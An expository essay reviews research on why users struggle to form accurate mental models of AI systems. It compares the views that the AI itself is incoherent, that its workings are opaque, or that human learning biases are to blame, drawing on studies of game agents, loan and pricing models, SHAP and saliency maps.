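In 2021, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, looked back on this experiment and the ones that followed. Since no explanation had suited every person and every situation, they hypothesised that one reason for the low success rates of XAI is that "the AI itself does not have a coherent model". A strict version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

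1. The AI has no coherent model.
2. A user can form a coherent mental model of an AI only if the AI has a coherent model for it to match.
3. Therefore, no explanation can give the user a coherent mental model of this AI.

Dodge and colleagues make a weaker claim. They describe a possible reason and an inherent difficulty, so their second premise need only be that users find it harder to form a coherent mental model if the AI lacks one. But the strict version makes it easier to see what would count against the idea.

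The second premise has simple counterexamples if having a model means being able to predict the world. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 19 degrees has no model of the room, yet its owner can have a completely accurate mental model of it. Users may also fail to understand a program that does have a good model. A strong chess program can predict the consequences of its moves many turns ahead, but a beginner watching it will have no idea what it will play next.

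The conclusion is also too strong, because people can form a coherent model of a partly disorderly system by predicting less of its behavior. A participant in the tank experiment might have believed only that the agent attacks enemies, spares friends when it can, and is otherwise hard to predict, and none of the 14 decisions would have contradicted that belief. This model would be coherent in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, although it would not have helped him choose between three enemy forts. A disorderly AI is therefore a greater obstacle to detailed mental models than to coherent ones.

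### Four meanings of "coherent model"

Whether the premises are true depends on what "coherent model" means. The term could mean at least four things, and the tank agent had some of them more fully than others.

| Meaning | What it requires | The tank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | The AI predicts what situation will follow each action | Had none |
| Model of itself | The AI represents its own workings or future behaviour | Had none, and its estimates assumed random actions that it no longer took |
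| Behaviour that a short rule captures | A person could state the rule briefly and apply it to new cases | Followed such rules in part |
| Unified internal representation | All the AI's calculations draw on the same internal concepts | Had six separate networks |

Dodge and colleagues do not say which meaning they intend when they first state the hypothesis. In describing how they set out to investigate it, they refer to "an AI with a model of itself", but they then explain that they needed a model-based agent, which learns how its environment changes and plans by looking ahead. Such an agent has a model of its environment, and it can predict how a battle will develop without representing how its own networks work. The team's next experiment used the environmental meaning, since it compared explanations with and without a tree of predicted future situations.

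In this sense, the first premise is true of the tank agent by definition. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) point out in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that people can inspect the situations a model-based agent predicts. A model-free agent has no such predictions for a user to inspect.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that no general method can take an agent trained by traditional reinforcement learning and work out afterwards what outcome its actions were meant to bring about. Information can go missing because different expected outcomes can produce the same estimate. For example, an estimate of 90 points could mean a certain gain of 90 or a nine-in-ten chance of 100, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

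However, Yau and colleagues also offer a remedy that does not require a model-based agent. They collect the missing information while the agent is training and show that the resulting explanations agree with the estimates it has learned. Even an agent that never predicts the future when it acts can therefore be given a faithful account of the outcomes its estimates are based on. The proof supports the claim that model-free agents lack information users want, but it does not rule out supplying that information by other means.

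If "coherent model" means a model of itself, the tank agent's paranoia is the most relevant evidence. The agent's estimates depended on how it would behave later, and they were wrong because they included attacks on friends that it had stopped making. Someone who took the reward bars at face value could have concluded that the agent was likely to attack its own side. The bars reported the estimates exactly, but the estimates did not match the agent's behaviour. This is a case of an AI passing on a mistaken model of itself to users. However, the error affected only one part of the estimates, and participants could learn about it. The eight who noticed it received extra marks.

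The second premise is most plausible when "coherent model" means behaviour that a short rule captures. Without such a rule, as with the bank whose scores jump up and down, users cannot form a detailed mental model that holds up in new cases. But the first premise then needs evidence, and the evidence about the tank agent is mixed. The agent followed a short rule in its treatment of enemy tanks, but may not have done so when choosing among similar forts. It may instead have followed a regular rule that was too long for a person to use. The problem would then be complexity, which is a form of opacity, and the hypothesis would be hard to distinguish from its main rival. The same uncertainty applies to the classifier in Colin and colleagues' study that confused kit foxes with red foxes.

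Later critics of AI have raised a similar concern about whether models have unified internal representations, a question Dodge and colleagues do not discuss. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites models that are trained on the paths of orbiting bodies but fail to apply Newton's laws to new tasks, falling back on rules of thumb specific to each task. Such an AI might answer correctly in every familiar case without containing any general idea for an explanation to convey. But a program without unified representations can still behave consistently. The tank agent's six networks shared no internal concepts, yet the agent always added up their outputs in the same way.

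### Agents that had memorised their moves

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) give evidence in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that some agents lack a general rule. They were in the same DARPA programme as the Oregon State team but studied different agents. One had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers the paths on a board while avoiding enemies. It used DQN, an early method for learning action values with a deep neural network. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, sometimes turning into a side path at the last moment.

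Druce and colleagues wanted to explain the agent's moves with counterfactuals. For example, the agent went west to avoid an enemy, and would have kept its original direction if the enemy had not been there. To check such explanations, they changed the situation and observed what the agent did, but they could find no consistent pattern in its reactions. After a long search for errors in their explanation software, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent itself.

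They then tested the agent by removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, and moving the player to other places. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even though a board with no enemies should be easier to play. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for others. In their view, this made its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who has no idea what he would do in a scene that isn't in the script.

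Druce and colleagues reached this conclusion, which is close to the incoherence hypothesis, by testing an agent rather than inferring it from users' difficulties. Like the programmer who trusted his .gitignore file, someone watching an ordinary game could believe that the agent was avoiding enemies and see nothing to contradict this.

Still, "unexplainable" is too strong. One can truthfully tell a user that the agent has memorised its moves and will probably fail on an unfamiliar board. That would help the user decide when to rely on the agent, though not predict its next turn. The researchers could not explain individual moves in terms of reasons such as avoiding an enemy.

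To find out how common the problem was, they trained agents in several games and control tasks. They compared DQN with PPO, which learns a policy for choosing actions, and MuZero, which plans with a learned model. All three did well in the environment where they had trained but poorly when it changed, sometimes even when the change was slight. More varied training helped. In CoinRun, a game that generates many different levels, PPO coped with 90 per cent of new levels after training on 10,000, and DQN with 80 per cent. Memorisation therefore depends partly on how people train an agent, and it would be wrong to assume that every neural network memorises.

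The comparison also shows that an agent with a model of its environment can still behave unreliably outside that model's range, and can be less robust than an agent without one. In CartPole, where an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, the researchers tested the agents from a much wider range of starting positions than they had met in training. PPO kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92 per cent of tests, and DQN in 82 per cent. MuZero, the agent with a model, did best of the three over 50 steps or fewer but came second over 500. It planned only 50 steps ahead because longer predictions took too much computing power. Druce and colleagues still think that MuZero was probably easier to explain where its predictions applied.

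They did not ask users to form a mental model of the memorising agent, so they could not show how much its disorder would have hindered users. Their main user study involved a different AI, which helped participants defend a base in a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game and could choose whether to hand part of their force to the AI. The researchers had designed the AI to fail under fixed conditions in about a third of the attacks. One version stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

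Many participants formed wrong mental models of this AI and were slow to give them up. Several dismissed it as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, saying, for example, that it was scared of large enemies. The incoherence hypothesis cannot explain these errors, since the AI's failures followed a definite rule. The errors seem to come from the participants' experience of people and of commercial games, whose designers try to make computer players behave as expected.

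Explanations improved participants' mental models and results once Druce and colleagues guided them through the display, had them read the explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Some participants used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left of the map so that the AI would not fail. They could do this because the AI followed a rule they could learn, though a strange one. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simple, consistent AI might therefore work better with people than a more capable one that is harder to predict.

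## The view that opacity is to blame

Druce and colleagues' StarCraft AI failed according to a definite rule, yet many participants formed wrong mental models of it. Researchers who blame opacity think this often happens. They think an AI may follow consistent rules, but users cannot follow its workings and have to rely on a simplified or false account. If so, users should form better mental models with a more accurate account, or with a system simple enough to understand without one.

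### Why a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made an influential case for this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations that come from a second, simpler model "must be wrong" in some cases. If the simple model agreed with the complicated one on every input, people could use the simple model and throw the other away. So if there is any reason to keep the complicated model, the two must disagree on some inputs.

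Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time. The explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Rudin concludes that the user therefore cannot trust the explanation or the model.

Rudin's argument applies to explanations that stand in for a whole model. An explanation of a single decision can be simple and exactly true. A bank might correctly tell an applicant that he would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. He would be misled only if he assumed the same was true for his neighbour, and she points out that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person.

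A simple model can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used it. She considers this possible but unproven, because the company keeps the program secret. Someone who believed such an explanation might predict most scores correctly and still be wrong about how a defendant's score would change if only their race were different.

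### A rule that fits 92 cases in 100

A simplified explanation can mislead even a user who understands it. In an invented example, a bank's program approves applicants who earn more than $40,000 a year, unless their debts exceed half their income. It also approves people who earn less if they have a guarantor. Among 100 applicants, 60 earn more than $40,000, and the program refuses five of them because of their debts. Of the other 40, it approves three who have guarantors. The bank tells its staff only that the program approves people who earn more than $40,000. This explanation matches the program's decisions in 92 cases but not in the other eight.

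Maria, a loan officer, perfectly learns the rule the bank teaches her. She predicts 92 of the program's decisions correctly and eight incorrectly, even though the program is entirely regular. If later applicants are similar, she has a 43 per cent chance of predicting the next ten decisions correctly (0.92¹⁰), but only a 1.5 per cent chance of predicting the next 50 correctly. A short user study could therefore record her mental model as accurate when a few months of work would reveal its errors.

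The bank could add the missing conditions, but this would make the explanation longer. Rudin gives a formula for the same trade-off in building transparent models, and it can also be used to choose an explanation:

Cost = share of cases wrong + λ × number of conditions

Here λ is the share of extra errors the bank would accept to shorten the explanation by one condition. The table shows the cost of three explanations for three values of λ.

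| Explanation | Conditions | Wrong cases | Cost if λ = 0.01 | Cost if λ = 0.04 | Cost if λ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 8 in 100 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Income and debts | 2 | 3 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Income, debts and guarantor | 3 | 0 in 100 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The full explanation is best when λ is 0.01. At 0.04, it is better to leave out the guarantor, and at 0.06 the one-line rule is best, even with its eight errors. The right value of λ depends on how much the staff can remember and how much harm the errors do.

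A second program might also agree with the income rule in 92 cases, but have eight exceptions that follow no pattern. Maria would again make 92 correct predictions and see eight contradicted. If the bank tried to improve its explanation of this program by listing the eight exceptions by name, the list would fit the first 100 applicants perfectly but would not help with the next 100, when about eight new exceptions would turn up. For the first program, the bank could add the three conditions, which would also fit the next 100.

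Researchers can test the opacity view by checking whether a fuller explanation helps people predict what the system will do in new cases. If predictions improve, the system's behavior follows some pattern that the shorter explanation left out. A lack of improvement is less conclusive, because researchers may not have found the conditions that determine the system's behavior, or users may not have been able to apply them.

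### When an explanation can be exact

Mathematicians can say fairly precisely when some explanations are faithful. Jessica, who writes on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reported a talk from 2023 in which the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg discussed such a result for SHAP. It concerns generalised additive models (GAMs), in which each input makes its own separate contribution to the output:

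Output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

(Some GAMs also transform this sum at the end.) If the model has this additive form, SHAP's numbers recover the contributions correctly, but they can mislead when inputs act in combination. Suppose a bank's program takes 40 points off an applicant's score if he has both large debts and a new job, but nothing for either alone. SHAP adds the two factors in both possible orders. The first factor added changes nothing and the second takes off 40 points, so each is assigned the average, a loss of 20. The applicant might then expect to gain 20 points by paying off his debts, when he would gain 40.

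Researchers have extended SHAP with extra terms for pairs, triples and larger combinations of inputs. The extended version is faithful if it includes combinations as large as any that the model uses. But a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes, too many for anyone to read. The guarantee of faithfulness is therefore most useful for models so simple that they hardly need explaining.

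*InstaSHAP* (2025) offers a practical test based on similar mathematics. A researcher trains a GAM on the same data as the complicated model. If the GAM is just as accurate or can easily reproduce the complicated model's predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset; otherwise, they may leave out something important. For pictures and text, the gap between the two kinds of model is still extremely large. This supports the opacity view for the AI that most people now use, since a short list of important inputs is unlikely to capture how it works.

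Some companies also have a reason to choose an explanation that hides the truth. A lender may not want rejected applicants to know exactly what they would have to change to get a loan. According to Jessica, von Luxburg argued that different existing methods can produce very different explanations of the same decision, so such a company can pick one that counts as faithful by some definition but leaves out the information that matters. She concluded that laws that guarantee a right to an explanation don't account for this.

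Explanations can also vary when nobody is trying to mislead, as when SHAP gives two different lists of factors for the same decision. That variation must come from the method, which fits the opacity view. But *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that explanations of two similar cases may differ because the AI's behaviour itself changes abruptly between them, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Variation of this kind is closer to the incoherence hypothesis.

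### Rudin's remedy

Rudin recommends that, for important decisions, developers build models that people can read instead of explaining complicated ones after the fact. One of her models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on data from Broward County, Florida.

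She disputes the common belief that a model must be complicated to be accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests, she says, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from understanding the results, which helped it find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. She therefore suggests a ban on black boxes for certain important decisions where an equally good transparent model exists.

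Her remedy has limits, which she partly concedes. Finding a good simple model takes skill and computing power. Deep learning greatly improved accuracy on images, and it is also harder to say what would make an image model understandable. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can do what a language model does. Her proposal is still practical for a court or a lender, however, and it makes the opacity view easier to test. If hidden workings prevent people from understanding an AI, people should understand it much better once they can see how it works.

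### Predicting a pricing model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. They saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

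The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw it as a black box. Within each group, the model used two of the facts for some participants and all eight for others. The two-fact formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in what participants did came from the presentation.

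In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions significantly better than the other groups (p < 0.001), and the second experiment confirmed this. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who saw this formula began to estimate prices much as the model did, even before seeing its prediction. This is good evidence that hidden workings can prevent people from forming an accurate mental model.

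But participants who saw the eight-fact formula made larger errors on average than any other group, including people who saw no formula. (The researchers had not planned this analysis, which compared the group with the other three combined.) A defender of the opacity view could reply that few people can work out eight terms in their heads, so the model was still opaque even with everything disclosed. That is reasonable, but people who saw no formula could not follow the calculation either, and they did better. The long formula seems to have made it harder to learn from the examples.

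Users also need to notice when a model is wrong, and seeing the formula did not help them do this in the study. One of the test cases was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and made no adjustment for the odd layout. The table shows whether people who saw a formula corrected this kind of mistake less than people with a black box.

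| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw a formula correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual layouts | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

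Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, participants may also have stuck too closely to their own guesses about the model's prediction. Those with a black box apparently assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed too low. Their mental model was wrong, but it led them to better estimates of the price. Transparency can therefore help people predict a model's output while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

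The formula did help the researchers themselves find the flaw. They saw that it added a large amount for each bathroom and designed the odd apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They knew what they were looking for, like the developers in Müller's review who used saliency maps to find faults. Their participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, and experts or people with more practice might have benefited more.

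People can fail even when a model is transparent, so opacity is not necessary for failure. Opacity can still contribute, and people's success with the two-fact formula in the prediction task suggests that it sometimes does. A failure also counts against the opacity view only if people misunderstood the program itself. Those who saw the two-fact formula had a fairly good mental model of the program but misjudged the apartments.

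### A linear classifier that people could not predict

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) found a more direct failure to understand a simple kind of model. Their 173 participants tried to predict whether two classifiers would label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The other was BERT, a neural network for language. Because people are poor at spotting fake reviews, the researchers did not expect participants to have strong ideas of their own about what the classifiers would do.

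Some participants saw explanations, shown as highlighted words, during practice, but nobody saw them in the test. Participants who had practised with the linear model's true weights predicted 54.5 per cent of its labels correctly, compared with 53.1 per cent for those who had no explanations and about 50 per cent for guessing. None of the explanations for BERT significantly improved predictions either. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the study could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

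This model was not transparent to its users, although researchers often describe linear models as transparent. It had a weight for every word in its vocabulary, but participants saw only the weights of the words in the reviews they read, and the rest were too many to add up by hand. The result is strong evidence that people can fail with an orderly model and a faithful explanation, but weaker evidence that they would fail with a model they could fully inspect.

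In a second task, participants edited each review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label without changing what the review said about the stay. They could try several edits and watch the confidence change. During practice with the linear model, participants who saw the weights reduced its confidence by 21.3 points, compared with 8.0 for those without explanations. In the test, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. The paper's text reports this difference as significant at the 5 per cent level, but its results table marks it as significant only at 10 per cent, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Participants who had practised with the weights reversed 16 per cent of labels in the test, compared with 15 per cent for the others. Practising with the weights therefore taught participants little, if anything, that they could use without the highlights.

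Rudin would not trust the explanation that proved most useful in the study. It came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT, which agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of a large set of reviews. During practice, one group saw the linear model's word weights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. In the test, without either aid, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points and reversed 31.6 per cent of its labels, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4 per cent for people who had seen no explanations.

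An explanation that is wrong in roughly one case in eight can therefore teach people something true and useful about a model. Rudin's conclusion that users cannot trust such an explanation is too strong if they only need to know which words push the output in which direction. But the same group predicted BERT's labels no better than people without explanations. They had learned some of the words that mattered without learning how BERT combined them. The researchers gave the list only to people who worked with BERT, so it might also have helped people who worked with the linear model.

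### What data scientists do with explanations

Even data scientists, who have training that laypeople lack, can misunderstand explanations of models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 to see how they used two tools to find common problems with models and data. One tool builds GAMs, which people can read directly, and the other is SHAP. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that many participants did not have an accurate mental model of SHAP's output. They still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use, and trusted it too much.

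These participants had to understand both the model and the tool that explained it. SHAP's numbers may describe a model correctly, but someone who misunderstands what they measure will still draw the wrong conclusions. The applicant in the loan example made this mistake when he assumed that paying off his debts would gain him the 20 points.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, later ran a controlled experiment with 119 people who work with machine learning. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers explain this by bounded rationality, the theory that people have limited time and attention and settle for an answer that seems good enough. Participants with a tool may have believed they understood the model before they had examined it properly.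 This counts against a simple version of the opacity view, in which any information about a system's workings brings people closer to understanding it.

### Whether users need to know what is inside

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) doubt that the inside of an AI is the right place to look for an explanation. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 artificial neurons, its roughly 150,000 connections, and every step of the calculation, but she still has no idea why she got that score.

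Cappelen and Dever point out that people have always given and understood reasons for what others do without knowing how the networks in their brains are built. Explaining what a system does, they argue, therefore does not require knowing its internal structure. They find it very tempting to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant, and that researchers who study an AI's internal calculations to explain it are making a mistake. They would look outside the system, for example at its history and its relations to the world.

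The first part of the argument is sound. People's brains are at least as hard to follow as Lucie's network, yet we often predict and understand one another well, so opacity alone is not enough to cause failure. But a system's internal structure may still matter. A driver can explain why a car is slow uphill without knowing how the engine works, but a mechanic who does know may find a fault that the driver cannot.

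A defender of inspection can also point out that people find it much easier to explain one another because they are so alike. If someone runs out of a burning building, we know why, since we would do the same. Cappelen and Dever themselves stress that AI systems have different hardware, different abilities and no childhood. Participants in a study by Druce and colleagues gave a wrong explanation of an AI's behavior when they explained it as they would a person's, saying that the AI was scared of large enemies.

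Another passage in their book supports the defender more. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that has learned to respond to photographs of stop signs. It may actually be responding to some other, very complicated property that its training photographs happened to share. Two networks trained on the same pictures can sort new pictures differently, and a change that no person would notice can make a network miss a sign. Someone who knew only how the network was trained and that it got good results could easily form a false mental model of it. Examining its workings might reveal what it was really responding to.

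Researchers can also find out by changing the pictures and seeing what happens, as Druce and colleagues did when they removed the enemies from the Amidar board. But they have to guess which changes are worth trying, and looking inside the system can narrow the choice, as it did for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues when they saw the value their formula gave to bathrooms. Lucie does not have to read the network herself, just as most people rely on a mechanic to learn why their car broke down. An engineer could examine the network, work out which facts about her lowered the score, and check the answer by changing those facts and running the program again. The engineer could then give her a short explanation.

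## The view that the difficulty lies in how people learn

Some researchers think the difficulty lies in how people learn. Even if an engineer gave Lucie a short, true explanation of her credit score, she would still have to learn from it. People overrate what they know and hold on to early beliefs, and they would probably do so whatever the AI was like. If so, better teaching should help users even when the AI and its explanations stay the same.

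### Bicycles and cockpits

People overestimate how well they understand machines far simpler than an AI. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked laypeople to rate their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena, and then to explain them. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports that psychologists first found the illusion with things such as bicycles and rainbows, and later with voting and mental disorders. It is weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking.

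Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate their understanding. People who can name the main parts of a machine often assume they know how it works, although they know little about what goes on inside those parts. It is also hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, so people cannot check whether they have one as easily as they can check whether they know the capital of France. And most people rarely have to explain complicated things, so they seldom discover the gaps in their knowledge. A list of the facts an AI used may encourage the same mistake, since a user can learn the list without learning how the AI combines the facts.

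A bicycle behaves coherently and its chain and pedals are in plain view, so neither of the other two views can explain why people overestimate how well they understand it. But people can be overconfident without their mental models failing, since someone who cannot explain how a bicycle works may still predict accurately what it will do when they pedal or brake.

Pilots have much more training than the average cyclist, and more reason to learn. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots who used a flight management system, a computer that can guide an aircraft along a planned route. It followed fixed rules programmed by engineers, and the pilots had manuals and training that covered it. In a simulator, the pilots could operate the system in ordinary situations, but they had gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual and urgent ones. The automation sometimes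 surprised them because it was not in the mode they thought it was in.

This case is less clear than the bicycle example, because Sarter and Woods put much of the blame on the design. The automation had many modes and gave pilots little feedback about which one was active. A pilot could read the whole manual and still not be able to follow what the computer was doing at a given moment, which is a form of opacity. But the computer followed rules its designers knew, and it had not learned anything from data. Trained people can therefore lose track of a system with none of the disorder the Oregon State team suspected in AI.

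### Confidence before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The AI was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. A table showed these facts, with a cell colored red if the fact raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it, according to the explanation method SHAP. Participants could also look up other requests, or invent a borrower and see the AI's estimate.

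Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also understood the effect of each value and how the facts interacted. The table shows the average ratings.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
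|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups gave significantly lower ratings at the end than after exploring the explanations. The online group's final ratings were even lower than those it gave before seeing any explanations. Out of eight questions, the online group had answered an average of 2.66 correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

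Participants with a moderator lost confidence when they had to write down how the AI worked, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had. The online group spent less time writing and stayed confident until they saw their results. Their later drop in confidence is weaker evidence of an illusion, because anyone who learns that he got most of a test wrong is likely to lower his rating, even if the first one was reasonable. A participant could have known which facts mattered most, and so deserved a rating of 4, without being able to predict the AI's estimates.

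Six participants thought aloud as they explored. They all realised that the facts interacted, but often misjudged how much. Some assumed that each fact would have a steady effect, for example that more dependants would always push the risk in the same direction. When they found cases that broke this assumption, they saw the AI's behaviour "as illogical". The seven facts allowed only 384 combinations, and the forest would always give the same estimate for the same combination, so these users were calling a fixed and rather small system illogical because it did not work as they expected.

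However, a list of 384 estimates may not follow any rule short enough to remember. The study had no simpler AI for comparison, so the low scores could be due to the forest's complexity as much as to the way people learn. More effort did not help much either. People with a moderator explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average and the online group for only 3.8, but their scores were almost the same, although the moderated group's wrong answers were significantly closer to the right ones. (The two groups also came from different populations, so time was not the only difference between them.)

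### Using oneself as the model

People who call an AI illogical seem to be comparing it with their own reasoning. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory of how people read saliency maps. They suggest that people initially expect an image classifier to choose the same label they would. When people see a map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The more alike the two maps look, the more they expect the AI to have chosen that label.

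If there are two possible labels, the theory gives each of them a weight:

Weight of a label = initial expectation × exp(λ × similarity)

The similarity between the maps runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly it affects people's judgement. Dividing one label's weight by the sum of both gives the probability that people will expect the AI to choose that label. One of the researchers' pictures offered a choice between a toaster and a quill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of people initially expect "toaster" and 30 per cent expect "quill", and that the AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill. If λ is 4, the weights are 0.7 × exp(0.8) = 1.56 and 0.3 × exp(3.2) = 7.36. People should now expect "quill" with a probability of 7.36 ÷ 8.92, or 83 per cent.

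To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 pictures, of which the classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. They asked 41 people to predict its choice between two labels without an explanation, and another 46 to do so with a saliency map. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each label. The researchers then used the theory to forecast the answers of people who had seen maps, based on these drawings and the predictions of people who had not. Across the pictures, the correlation between forecast and actual accuracy was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the pictures ranked in the same order on both.

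This figure slightly overstates the evidence for the theory. Yang and colleagues preregistered their main hypotheses but not this analysis. Even people without maps picked the true label 73 per cent of the time, so they tended to predict the classifier's answer correctly only when that answer was right. Any forecast that started from their answers would have reproduced some of that pattern. Stronger evidence is that the full theory predicted responses significantly better than a version without the comparison of maps (p = 0.006).

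It is also uncertain whether people expected the AI to think as they did or just to be correct. The pictures were easy for people to label, so either assumption would usually lead them to predict the same answer.

If the theory is right, a faithful explanation can mislead people. A classifier might correctly recognise a toaster from the kitchen worktop around it. A person who would have pointed to the slots will see little resemblance between the AI's map and their own, and may conclude that the AI chose something else. In the experiment, the maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. People with maps did worse than people without them on 33 of the 89 pictures.

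In such cases, users make errors because of how they read the map, but the errors would disappear if the classifier attended to the same things as people do. The cause is therefore the mismatch between how users read the map and what the classifier attends to. Researchers could reduce this mismatch by changing what the AI attends to or by teaching users not to expect it to attend to the same things they do.

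### First impressions and firm beliefs

The order in which users see a system's successes and mistakes affects what they learn. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students had 30 cooking videos and an AI that could search them for an action, an object or a place. The AI was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. Everyone checked the same rules, but some students began with four that brought out the AI's strengths and others with four that brought out its weaknesses. About half the students also saw explanations of the AI's answers. The researchers analysed the results of 110 students.

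Students who saw the AI's weaknesses early later underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in their estimates. But they made significantly fewer mistakes when checking the rules, apparently because they relied less on the AI. Students who saw its strengths early judged those strengths more accurately but trusted the AI too much. The order made no significant difference to how well students judged the weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues suspect this was because many errors were hard to notice, since students had to look through the videos the AI had not picked out to see what it had missed.

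The order of the rules accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in students' mistakes, and the task took about 20 minutes. But by the end both groups had worked through the same rules with the same AI, so neither the AI's coherence nor its opacity can explain the difference between the groups.

Students who saw explanations were no better at predicting whether the AI would match a picture to a search. They were right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for students without explanations and 50 per cent for guessing. Yet they were significantly more confident in their predictions. This agrees with the online part of Chromik and colleagues' study, in which explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding.

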